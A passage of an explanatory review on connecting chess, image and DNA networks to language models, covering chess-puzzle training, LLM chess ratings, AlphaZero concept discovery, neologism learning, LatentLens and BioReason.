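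As in LLAMIA's training, the method compares eight attempts at the same position. If only the best move earns a reward and none of the attempts finds it, all eight get 0 and the model learns nothing. With graded rewards, they might get 0.67, 0.52, 0.31 and so on, so training can favour the better ones. In the experiments, two of the three models failed completely when only the best move was rewarded.

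Even with graded rewards, every model levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was right. Chess networks with a rating of 1800 solve 66.5%, and the network that supplied the rewards solves 95.4%. Before the reinforcement learning, Hwang and colleagues also tried training two of the models on 1,000 examples of o3's chess reasoning. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but the plateau stayed about the same, and Llama's results got worse.

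Hwang and colleagues then tested whether the original language models understood the board. They gave each model a position in standard notation and up to five moves, and asked for the resulting position. Every model scored 0%. When asked to pick the better of two moves, the best model was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Training did not improve the models when the list of legal moves was left out.

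The first of these tests is harsh, since a single wrong character can make an answer fail, but the published examples also show serious confusion. In one position where White's queen can take an undefended rook, the trained 7-billion-parameter model describes White as having two queens and a rook, then gives up the queen for a pawn.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the models had seen too little chess in their original training, and that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has. The results for C1-4B support part of this conclusion, because reinforcement learning improved the model once it had learned some chess from the explanations. They also suggest that later training can supply the missing knowledge. Tang and colleagues used about 40 times as many explanations as Hwang and colleagues, and based theirs on Stockfish's solutions.

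The plateau is weak evidence about how well language can convey a chess network's knowledge, because the language model received that knowledge only as one number per attempt, with no explanation, and could barely identify which pieces were on the board.

### How well general models play from text

General language models were very weak at chess until recently. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 of them play a program that chooses legal moves at random. The 29 models without a separate reasoning step won 0.7% of their games on average. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Google's chess leaderboard. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that their written reasoning refers to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety, which are also terms in Stockfish 8's evaluation.

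The newest models appear in chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard. They get the position, a board drawn in text characters, the moves so far and their own earlier reasoning, but no engine. A model that makes an illegal move gets one more try before it loses the game. The table gives selected ratings from November 2026, using each model's best-rated setting.

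| Model | Rating | 95% range | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| o3 | 1334 | 1079–1589 | 27 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 681 | 539–823 | 52 |

Chessbenchllm estimates that Gemini 4 Carbon's rating corresponds to about 2130 in over-the-board chess, the level of a strong club player.

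These ratings depend heavily on the test. Chessbenchllm rates Gemini 3.1 Pro close to the 2201 that Bhaskar and colleagues measured. But at the same high reasoning effort, it rates GPT-5.6-Sol at 1587 and GPT-5.6-Luna at 735, while Bhaskar and colleagues report 2071 and 1822. Estimates for o3 range from 758 (Kolasani and colleagues, at low reasoning effort) to 1686 (a Kaggle ranking reported by Chessdom). The tests use different opponents, prompts, rating scales and rules for illegal moves.

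Chess strength also doesn't closely match general ability. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a 2023 model that doesn't reason before it answers, is rated 1643 on the same leaderboard, above GPT-5.6-Sol. This fits Hwang and colleagues' view that exposure to chess in training matters a great deal, although the leaderboard doesn't show what each model was trained on.

The best general models have thus become fairly strong at chess without receiving any chess network's activations. Written strategies now look more promising than they did with o3 and gpt-oss-120b, because a stronger player should lose less when it follows one. A stronger player will also need less help with ordinary puzzles, so expert puzzles, of which GPT-5 solved only 31%, would better test whether an engine's written advice can improve a strong model's play.

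## Concepts that have no human name

The written strategies and concept labels described so far rely on ideas that people already have words for. A network that learned chess only by playing itself may also contain concepts that nobody has named. Probes for human concepts cannot reveal these, and neither can the fading of human concepts in deeper layers.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for unnamed concepts in AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), distinguishes knowledge found only in machines from knowledge that people also have, which is where McGrath and colleagues had searched. Its example of machine-only knowledge is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, the 37th of their second game, which surprised both Lee and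 the commentators.

### Finding a concept by comparing two plans

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. Kim and colleagues made the same assumption for their chess commentary, but they could use Stockfish's scores to identify where each concept was present.

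Schut and colleagues used AlphaZero's search instead of such labels. For each position, they took the line of play AlphaZero preferred and a line it rated clearly lower. If a concept is the reason for the preferred plan, it should be more strongly present along that line than the other.

```
find the weights v with the smallest total size |v1| + |v2| + ...

such that, at every step of the two lines,
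v · (activations in the preferred line)  >=  v · (activations in the worse line)
```

The dot means the same weighted sum that a linear probe computes. Weights of zero would satisfy this formula, so a working version also needs a minimum lead. As an invented example, suppose AlphaZero has three activations and the minimum lead is 2.

| | Preferred line | Worse line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
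| After one move | 3, 2, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 1, −1 |
| After two moves | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 3, −1, 0 |

Weights of 1, 0, 0 give leads of 2 and 3. Weights of 0.9, 0.2, 0 also work, with leads of 2 and 2.5, but the method picks the first set because its total size is 1 instead of 1.1. Preferring a smaller total leaves most weights at zero, as in the earlier probes of AlphaZero. The purpose here is to remove anything irrelevant.

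Some plans are good because they prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. For these, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. They also compared the preferred line with worse lines that branch off from it later, because each comparison rules out some directions that fit only by coincidence. Many such directions probably remain, since the layers they searched have 16,384 activations each. The method therefore depends heavily on the filters that follow.

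### Teaching the concept to another network

The first filter tests whether a second network can learn the concept from examples. Schut and colleagues searched for more positions in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a worse one. They call these positions prototypes of the concept and split them at random into a training set and a test set.

The student was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. It had to have learned chess but not the concept, so the experiment used the latest version whose top move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

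Schut and colleagues then trained the student until its move probabilities on the training prototypes were close to the finished network's. Finally, they counted how often the two networks chose the same move in the test prototypes, which the student had not seen.

A student could improve on a concept simply because it had a stronger teacher. To check, the researchers trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games and tested both students on prototype and random positions. The student trained on prototypes improved more on the concept. In the published examples, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought it to a level that AlphaZero needed 10,000 to 250,000 further training steps of self-play to reach.

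The student trained on prototypes also improved more on the random positions. This weakens the evidence that it learned one particular concept, because the prototypes may just be more instructive in general. Training a student on one concept and testing it on another would help distinguish the two explanations.

Schut and colleagues use the concept's direction only to choose the examples, and the student learns entirely from positions and move probabilities. The student also starts with a great advantage over a language model, because it has the same architecture and early training as its teacher.

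### Checking that the concept is new

A teachable concept may already be familiar to every strong player. Schut and colleagues reduced this risk from the start by using positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. They then compared AlphaZero's activations on its own games with those on grandmasters' games.

They first counted how many independent directions the activations covered in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and 17,184 from human games. In layer 19, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and the human games 7,857. The boards themselves covered almost the same number (728 and 730), so the difference is not explained by AlphaZero's games containing more varied positions.

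They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction from the main directions in the human games, and again from the same number of main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teachability test. Of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teachability test and 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

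The novelty score measures what happens in games, which is only indirect evidence of what people know. Grandmasters may understand a plan but rarely get to play it. AlphaZero's activations may also vary more on its own games simply because it trained on them.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the concepts. They recruited four grandmasters who had all held a world championship title. Each grandmaster got three or four concepts that none of the others got, with four puzzles per concept in each phase.

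The grandmasters first tried one set of puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

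Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores went up for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, which is too small to be consistent with its own counts. Results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and worsened for two, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which would still be unlikely to arise by chance but is much weaker evidence than a standard error of 0.12 would give.

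It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. All four saw AlphaZero's solutions, so there was no control group to measure how much they would have improved through practice alone. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first puzzles may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general, but argue that players at this level do so anyway.

A better design would include final puzzles from concepts the player had not studied. If scores rose just as much on those, practice or priming would explain the improvement. The student network experiment had roughly this kind of control, using random positions, but the grandmaster experiment did not.

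### Describing a plan and describing what plans share

The grandmasters never saw a name or description of any concept. Schut and colleagues taught the concepts by example because written explanations might have introduced errors. One of their puzzles suggests why the concepts would have been hard to explain in words.

In this puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight and has the better position. If the pawn were still on its original square, the same sacrifice would lose.

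Describing that plan takes only about 80 words. In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to d2 and later sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Both plans are easy to describe, but it is hard to say what they have in common.

Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. This description would also fit many positions unrelated to the concept. They also compared the concept's direction with those of named concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces, but these links narrow down its meaning only a little.

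AlphaZero may have a precise concept here that people can't yet express. Or the two plans may share very little, and the method may have found a direction that happens to fit both. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from zero correct answers out of four to two, which is too small a change to decide between these explanations.

### Teaching a language model a new word

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that people and machines do not share. Its method, neologism learning, trains only the embedding of a new word, as in the experiments with Gemma-3-4B-IT described earlier. Kim also worked on the AlphaZero study.

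For each of the seven traits in those experiments, Hewitt and colleagues took 700 questions and had a stronger model answer each one three times in a way that showed the trait. Training adjusted the embedding to make these answers more likely, both in absolute terms and compared with Gemma's usual answers. When they trained without the comparison, the average share of the gap closed fell from 92% to 70%.

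Another experiment comes closer to a concept without a name. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for answers to which Gemini, a larger model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. No ordinary adjective means this. With the new word in the prompt, 67% of Gemma's answers met the condition, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Gemma probably learned in part to be brief, since 63% of these answers were also short. The experiment did not test whether Gemma could define the word.

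Stronger models may not need a trained word as much. When Hewitt and colleagues put ten examples of a trait in the prompt, Gemma closed an average of 46% of the gap across five traits, while Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%. Like the grandmasters, Gemini could learn much of a concept from a few examples.

### Asking for a definition

Gemma could often give some description of its new words, even though its training included no descriptions of them. Hewitt and colleagues asked it for synonyms and also asked it 12 questions, such as what kind of answers the word describes. Gemini-2.5-Flash summarized the replies as an instruction. Each definition then replaced the new word in the prompt, as described earlier.

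Each new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding of an existing word, either "accurate" or "single". The table shows how much of the gap each version closed.

| Trait | Starting word | Some of Gemma's synonyms | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | accurate | detailed, extensive, lengthy | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | accurate | exact, precise, identical | 105% | 110% | 58% |
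| One sentence | accurate | statement, declaration, record | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | single | solitary, lone, isolated | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | single | unmatched, unrivaled, unique | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | single | ineffective, unproductive, inefficient | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | single | small, tiny, little | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Many of these synonyms seem to come from the starting word. "Solitary", "lone" and "isolated" are good synonyms for "single" but are unrelated to saying "like" all the time. The most effective synonym for that trait was "single" itself. "Unrivaled" seems to combine both meanings, because it is a compliment that also means there is only one of something. Training evidently changed the embedding's effect more than it changed Gemma's description of it.

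A sensible synonym can also fail to have the intended effect. "Detailed" is a reasonable word for long answers, but asking Gemma for a detailed answer made its replies slightly shorter. "Lack", the odd synonym from an earlier trial with one-sentence answers, worked much better and also worked on another model. Asking Gemini-2.5-Flash for "a lack answer" cut its median reply from 37 sentences to 4. When Gemma explained the new word, it falsely called it Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and made up a pronunciation.

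A longer description can pass the test by producing behaviour that scores highly but differs in kind from the training examples. The description for wrong answers scored 127% because it includes instructions to reply with random words or characters and to leave sentences unfinished. Such replies are certainly wrong, more so than the training examples, which were factually mistaken or otherwise flawed answers. Capping each score at 100% would lower the average for the longer descriptions from 83% to 78%.

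Some of the descriptions may not come from Gemma's understanding. When asked to describe flattering answers, Gemma once called them robotic and overly formal. But its replies to the questionnaire were full of compliments, and Gemini's summary told the model to open with a compliment. Gemini probably inferred the trait from these examples. Hewitt and colleagues suspect something similar happened with the trait of saying "like".

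Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* that a model asked about a new word occasionally answers with other words it has invented. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work with Gemma, explicitly leaves open under what conditions a model can describe what it has learned.

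### Whether a learned word is more than a soft token

A learned word is a soft token that keeps the same vector wherever it is used and stands for a kind of thing, as "fork" does. LLAMIA's bridge instead computes new soft tokens for every chess position, so they describe that particular position.

In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues also emphasize that people can put a learned word anywhere in a sentence and combine it with other words, whereas a conventional soft prompt goes in front of every input. They later measured how well this works. The first column of figures is for words trained with a single sentence pattern, and the second is for words trained for about ten times as many steps with 16 patterns, six of them negative.

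| How the prompt uses the word | One pattern | 16 patterns |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original training | 101% | 94% |
| In various sentences | 75% | 96% |
| With "not" | 76% | 89% |
| Together with another new word | 52% | 76% |

A vector thus becomes more like a word if training uses it in more ways, so the two seem to differ in degree. Some of the vectors were unusually long, which may put them far from the embeddings of real words. Penalizing length improved most of these results but lowered the score for two new words together to 54%.

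Gemma could read its new words but not write them, because Hewitt and colleagues added nothing to the output part of the network. Others have since removed this limit. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a version that also trains an output vector for the word and teaches the word through questions about its meaning as well as through requests. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) reports that a small model that processes images and text learned the invented words "wug" and "wugs" in an experiment with images, then wrote the singular after "one hungry" and the plural after "three hungry". A language model could in principle learn a word from something other than text, then use it in its own sentences.

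### Giving AlphaZero's concept a word

A small experiment in the position paper suggests how to combine the two lines of work. Hewitt and colleagues had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. The word was meant to capture what Gemma scores highly. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it later scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. Many of Gemma's lowest-scoring answers were refusals, and it also refused when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" good.

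For a chess concept, AlphaZero's choices could replace Gemma's scores. The prompt would contain a prototype position and ask for "a ___ plan", with the new word in the blank. The good answer would be AlphaZero's line, in which the bishop goes to g5 first, and the rejected answer would be the natural move to e3. After training, the researchers would ask the language model to define the word.

This would work only with a language model that already understands chess positions well. A single new embedding can direct a frozen model towards something it can already do, but it can't teach the model to read a board, so Hwang and colleagues' models would fail. QUEEN would be a better candidate, and so would a strong general model if its developer allowed the training.

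A shortage of examples could be another obstacle. Hewitt and colleagues used 2,100 training examples per word, while a grandmaster saw four solved puzzles per concept. A program can search for more prototypes, but it may not find thousands for a rare concept. DeepMind also keeps AlphaZero's code and games private, so outsiders would have to find new concepts in Leela.

The definition would need a stricter test than those for Gemma's words. A definition as general as "look for a surprising quiet move" might improve the language model's play on the test positions without being specific to the concept. Researchers could check for this by including positions from other AlphaZero concepts, where a specific definition should help much less. They could also give the definition to one group of strong players and solved puzzles to another, then see which group did better on new positions.

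### Are new words necessary?

In the position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people cannot understand AI systems with their existing vocabulary. They expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks. A word gives a complex idea a short name, so people can use it often and combine it with other words. Without the word "house", people would have to say "a building for people to live in" every time, and there would be no "houseboat" or "courthouse".

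Hewitt and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that a longer description is enough because people often extend their knowledge by combining words they already have. They concede that a description may exist for any concept, though it might be long and cumbersome. This weakens their claim considerably, because if a description always exists, new words are a convenience whose value depends on how often somebody needs the concept.

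The results with Gemma mostly support the opposing view, but only for traits that people already had words for. The journal version of the AlphaZero study argues against that view for truly new concepts, because the words in any description already have meanings and will make the concept sound like an old one. The vague description of the concept behind the bishop move to g5 fits this argument, but it would be just as vague if there were no single concept to describe.

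A new word doesn't explain anything by itself. The position paper accepts this, and distinguishes referring to a concept from understanding it. If someone told a grandmaster that the bishop move is "a wug plan", the grandmaster would still need the examples. In chess teaching, a word like "fork" comes with both a definition and examples, so we don't entirely have to choose between new words and longer descriptions.

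Researchers who find something in a network that resembles a human concept tend to give it the human name, then assume that the two are the same. A new word, whatever its length, helps avoid this mistake. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a unit in a language model that became known as the "sentiment neuron". The feature in BT4 for threats of mate by the queen is a similar case, because it is active in only 10% of the positions that fit that description. A made-up name would remind people that they don't yet know what happens in the other 90%.

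## Image and DNA networks connected to language models

Most of the methods for connecting other networks to language models come from work on images, including both bridge designs used for chess.

DeepMind's *Flamingo* (2022) used the gated cross-attention that QUEEN later adapted. Flamingo keeps a language model frozen and places new blocks between its layers. The smallest version has a block before every layer of a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. The largest has one before every seventh layer of a 70-billion-parameter model, and its new blocks contain 10 billion parameters. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a small transformer first condenses the image network's output, and the blocks then read the result. Each of QUEEN's blocks instead reads a different layer of the chess network.

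*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes LLaVA, which uses a simpler bridge. LLaVA multiplies each vector from an image network by one trained matrix and puts the results into the language model's input as soft tokens. Training first adjusts only the matrix, using image captions, and then adjusts the matrix and the language model together. LLAMIA uses the same order. *Large Multimodal Models* (2023) reports that on 90 new questions about images, LLaVA got 85% of GPT-4's score, with GPT-4 as the judge.

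### One matrix, three kinds of image network

LLaVA's image network, CLIP, learned from pictures paired with captions, which may make its vectors easy to translate into words. Leela was trained without text, so an image network also trained without text would better indicate how easily a chess network's vectors can be translated.

Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, compared three image networks whose training involved different amounts of language. They connected each one to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters that had learned only from text. For each pair, they kept both networks frozen and trained only a single matrix to connect them, using about 3 million captioned pictures.

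A single matrix can do much less than LLAMIA's three-layer bridge, so Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if GPT-J described the pictures correctly, GPT-J and the image network must already represent the world in similar ways.

The table gives their results. The caption scores measure overlap with captions written by people, with more weight on informative words. COCO and NoCaps are collections of test pictures. For the last column, the networks processed photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and a caption counted as correct if it named the right animal.

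| Image network | What it learned to do | Soft tokens | COCO | NoCaps | Right animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFRN50, random weights | Nothing | 2 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.4% |
| BEIT | Fill in hidden parts of pictures | 196 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 13% |
| NFRN50 | Sort pictures into named categories | 2 | 36.2 | 28.5 | 43% |
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 144 | 54.9 | 43.9 | 59% |
| BEIT with extra training | Also sort pictures into named categories | 196 | 51.0 | 45.3 | – |

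BEIT was trained on images alone, without text or labels, yet its captions scored about four times as high as those from a network with random weights. Evidently, a single matrix was enough to carry some of what BEIT had learned into GPT-J. But image networks whose training involved more language produced better captions.

The three networks also differ in design and in the number of soft tokens. The number of tokens can't explain the ranking, because NFRN50 with two did better than BEIT with 196. The cleanest comparison is in the last row, where Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT trained further on the same pictures, this time with category names. Its architecture and number of soft tokens were unchanged, but its caption scores more than doubled and passed CLIP's on NoCaps.

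Training more of the system brought little benefit. When Merullo and colleagues trained NFRN50 along with the matrix, its scores fell slightly, to 35.3 and 27.3. A version with CLIP that also trained the image network and small additions to GPT-J scored 47.5 and 38.7, below the version that trained only the matrix.

### What BEIT conveyed

BEIT seldom led GPT-J to the right animal, but the wrong animals were usually similar to the right one. A picture of a squirrel might produce a caption about a rabbit. Merullo and colleagues measured this similarity with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree of categories. The score is twice the depth of the narrowest category that contains both words, divided by the sum of the two words' depths. If "squirrel" and "rabbit" are both at depth 10 and their narrowest shared category is at depth 8 (invented numbers), their similarity is 16/20, or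 0.8.

When a caption failed to name the animal, the average similarity was about 0.8 for all three image networks. All 50 animals are mammals, so any two of them are fairly close in the tree, which makes this figure less impressive. A more informative measure uses the 85 properties listed with the photographs, such as claws, stripes and living in the jungle. An animal and the one it was most often mistaken for agreed on 62% of these properties with BEIT, 68% with NFRN50 and 59% with CLIP.

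Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT conveys what an animal looks like and where it lives about as well as the other networks, but not which animal it is. BEIT's vectors formed their clearest group around animals that live in water, while NFRN50's and CLIP's vectors grouped by species.

The names are missing partly because of BEIT itself, not only because of the matrix. Linear probes on the three image networks showed that BEIT usually encodes fine distinctions less well than the other two. It was trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and filling in a patch of fur doesn't require distinguishing a squirrel from a rabbit.

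Approximate information about a picture can make a language model less accurate on questions that need exact answers. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-J questions about pictures, along with four worked examples. Without the picture, GPT-J guessed from the question and got 37.0% right. With BEIT's soft tokens, it got only 31.7% right. Mistaking a bus for another vehicle, for example, could cause this kind of error. NFRN50's soft tokens raised the score only to 39.2%, so good captions are weak evidence that a language model can answer detailed questions about the same picture.

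### What this suggests for chess

Like BEIT, Leela was trained without words. A simple bridge to Leela might therefore convey the general character of a position, such as an exposed king, but blur distinctions that only matter to people who name them. For example, it might blur the distinction between pins and skewers. In both, a piece attacks two others along a line, and the attack is called a pin if the more valuable piece is behind and a skewer if it is in front. The pin experiments described earlier also suggest this, since a broader direction had a larger effect than the one for pins.

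A chess network should represent threats more clearly than BEIT represents animal species. BEIT could succeed at its training task without distinguishing squirrels from rabbits, but a chess network that can't distinguish a threatened queen from a safe one will lose games. Probes of AlphaZero and Leela support this, since they detected specific threats and future moves very well. As a rule of thumb, a chess network will represent a distinction sharply if that distinction often changes the best move.

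The bridge's own training also matters. QUEEN's bridge, which is much more flexible than a single matrix, was trained on questions about the board and learned to name pieces almost perfectly, although the chess network's training had never included those names. A bridge can evidently learn simple vocabulary by itself if it is trained on the right questions.

Researchers could follow the example of the improved version of BEIT by training a copy of Leela to predict the themes of Lichess puzzles, such as "fork" and "pin", then freezing it and building the bridge. Millions of labelled puzzles are available. LLAMIA and QUEEN left their chess networks unchanged, so neither shows whether this training would help.

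### Where image vectors turn into words

GPT-J wrote sensible captions from BEIT's soft tokens, but the matrix may only have supplied vectors that GPT-J's own layers then translated into words.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) investigated where a similar system translates images into language. In their system, a single matrix connects an image network trained without labels to a frozen language model. They couldn't decode the matrix's output directly into words that described the picture. The translation took place deeper in the language model, partly in individual neurons.

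A neuron of this kind computes one number, its activation, from the vector at a position in the text. It then multiplies the activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the vector. To find the neurons that mattered for a caption, Schwettmann and colleagues estimated how much each one contributed to the score of a caption word. To use invented numbers, if a neuron has an activation of 2 and each unit of activation raises the score of "horse" by 0.3, its estimated contribution is 0.6.

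Schwettmann and colleagues then applied the language model's final output step to each neuron's fixed weights to see which words the neuron makes more likely. Some neurons responded to the same visual concept in different pictures and promoted matching words. They report that interfering with these neurons systematically changed the captions. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows that the language model used the neurons.

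The language model had learned only from text, so the neurons presumably already handled the same concepts in sentences, and the matrix learned to produce vectors that activate them. A bridge to a chess network could in principle work the same way, by activating whatever the language model already uses to process text about forks.

### Reading the vectors by comparison with sentences

The failure to decode image vectors into words may have been partly due to the method used. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LatentLens* that earlier studies compared these vectors with the wrong things.

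The obvious method is to find the nearest vector in the language model's embedding table. Another is to apply the model's output step, as though the model had to write a word at that point. Both can return only single tokens, many of which are word fragments. The output step also tends to return the next word instead of the current one. For a picture containing the printed word "couch", it returned "potato".

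LatentLens compares a vector with the vectors of words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran almost 3 million picture captions through the language model and saved the vectors for the captions' words at eight layers. For each image vector, LatentLens finds the saved vectors that point in the most similar direction and returns the captions they came from. For part of a clock tower, for example, it finds the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

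Krojer and colleagues tested 15 combinations of image network and language model. They counted a vector as readable if GPT-5 judged that at least one of its five best matches fitted the marked part of the picture.

| What the method compares an image vector with | Readable vectors |
|---|---|
| The embedding table | 32% |
| The output step | 24% |
| Words in captions (LatentLens) | 68% |

The standard is generous, because a match can also count if it refers to something elsewhere in the picture. All three methods benefit from this, so it doesn't explain the difference between them. The choice of captions might explain some of the difference. Captions contain many words for visible things, so even a random caption word is more likely to fit a photograph than a random entry from a language model's vocabulary, which contains many word fragments and punctuation marks. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge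 that their choice of text may influence the results. Judging the same matches against unrelated photographs would show how large that influence is.

The systems varied widely around this average. In Molmo-7B-D, which is widely used, 86% of the vectors were readable, compared with 33% to 35% in two systems with more than 30 billion parameters.

Krojer and colleagues found that even before the language model's first layer, the soft tokens were most similar to vectors from the middle of the model, often from layer 8 or 16. By that point, the vector for "bank" usually contains enough information from the sentence to distinguish a river bank from a financial one. The bridge thus seems to produce vectors closer to a word's meaning in context than to its meaning in isolation. This is compatible with Schwettmann and colleagues' result, since a vector can have a clear meaning before the model converts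 it into a particular word to write.

It also helps to explain why Patel and colleagues got gibberish when they replaced soft prompts with the nearest words in the embedding table, which may be a poor place to look for a soft prompt's meaning.

One of the image networks, DINOv2, was trained without any text. Its vectors were about as readable as the others, but captions based on them scored an average of 4.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for the two networks that had learned from text. As with BEIT, vectors from a network trained without language can match roughly the right words but leave out much of what a good description needs.

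Krojer and colleagues did not examine whether the readable meanings affect what the language model writes.

The same method could work for chess. One version of QUEEN has a separate soft token for each square. The text could come from human commentary, such as the collection by Jhamtani and colleagues. If the soft token for f7 was close to "weak" in a sentence about a weak f7 pawn, the bridge would have linked Leela's activations to an idea the language model already had. A soft token with no close match would be harder to interpret. It might encode a concept that has no name, or one that the commentary doesn't mention.

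### BioReason: a DNA network and a language model

DNA is a sequence of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Networks such as Evo2 learn to predict these sequences, much as a language model learns to predict text. Their activations help identify harmful mutations, but the networks can't explain in words why a mutation is harmful.

*BioReason* (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) connected Evo2 to Qwen3, the language model family that LLAMIA also uses. BioReason receives a normal and a mutated version of a stretch of DNA, which usually differ by one to three letters. Evo2, which stays frozen, processes each version, and a single trained layer converts its activations for each DNA token into one soft token. Each version can have up to 2,048 tokens, so the language model can receive about 4,000 soft tokens, compared with 32 for each position in LLAMIA.

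The main task is to identify which of 37 diseases a mutation causes. The prompt also includes text about the gene and a pathway, the chain of molecules the gene affects. In the paper's example, the pathway leads from one form of the protein actin to another through the gene PFN1. BioReason correctly identified the disease as ALS, which destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, and explained its answer in ten steps.

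In two further tasks, the model must predict whether a mutation is harmful. One covers mutations in DNA that codes for proteins, and the other covers insertions, deletions and similar changes in such DNA. In both tasks, the text gives only the gene and the chromosome. The table shows accuracy on all three tasks. When Qwen3 is used alone, it receives the DNA as ordinary letters in its prompt.

| System | Name the disease | Harmful or not, coding mutations | Harmful or not, insertions and deletions |
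|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleotide Transformer alone | 86.6% | 60.9% | 67.9% |
| Evo2 alone | 88.3% | 70.1% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-4B alone, DNA as letters | 90.0% | 49.0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-4B with Nucleotide Transformer | 95.9% | 60.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-4B with Evo2 | 95.2% | 80.2% | 83.9% |
| The same after reinforcement learning | 98.3% | – | – |

Fallahpour and colleagues emphasize the rise from 86% to 98% on the disease task. The 86% is the score of Nucleotide Transformer, an older DNA network that didn't receive the text about genes and pathways, and the 98% is the score of their best system. Qwen3 alone is a better comparison because it received both the text and the DNA letters. It scored 90.0%, and adding Evo2 without reinforcement learning raised the score to 95.2%. That is a difference of 15 correct answers on 290 test questions, based on a single training run of each system.

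The results on the two harmful-mutation tasks are more convincing. Qwen3 alone did poorly, and Qwen3 combined with Evo2 did much better than either model alone. Replacing Nucleotide Transformer with Evo2 as the connected DNA network raised accuracy by 18 to 19 percentage points, which would be hard to explain if the soft tokens had no effect on the language model's answers. On the disease task, the two DNA networks gave almost the same result.

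The disease task depends much more on general knowledge. Mutations in PFN1 can cause ALS, and a language model that has read this can answer from the gene's name without using the DNA.

### Who checked the explanations?

Fallahpour and colleagues call BioReason's explanations interpretable and say researchers can use them to scrutinize its logic, but they measure only its final answers. They support the claim about the explanations with one example, PFN1, whose steps they describe as plausible. In an appendix, they infer that the quality of the reasoning is stable across diseases, but the figures there also measure only how accurately BioReason names the disease.

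The training didn't check the explanations either. BioReason first learned from explanations that another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had written with the help of a biological database. In the reinforcement learning that followed, BioReason earned 2 points for naming the correct disease. It earned smaller rewards for short answers and for explanations with the right opening and closing markers, but no points were deducted for false statements between those markers.

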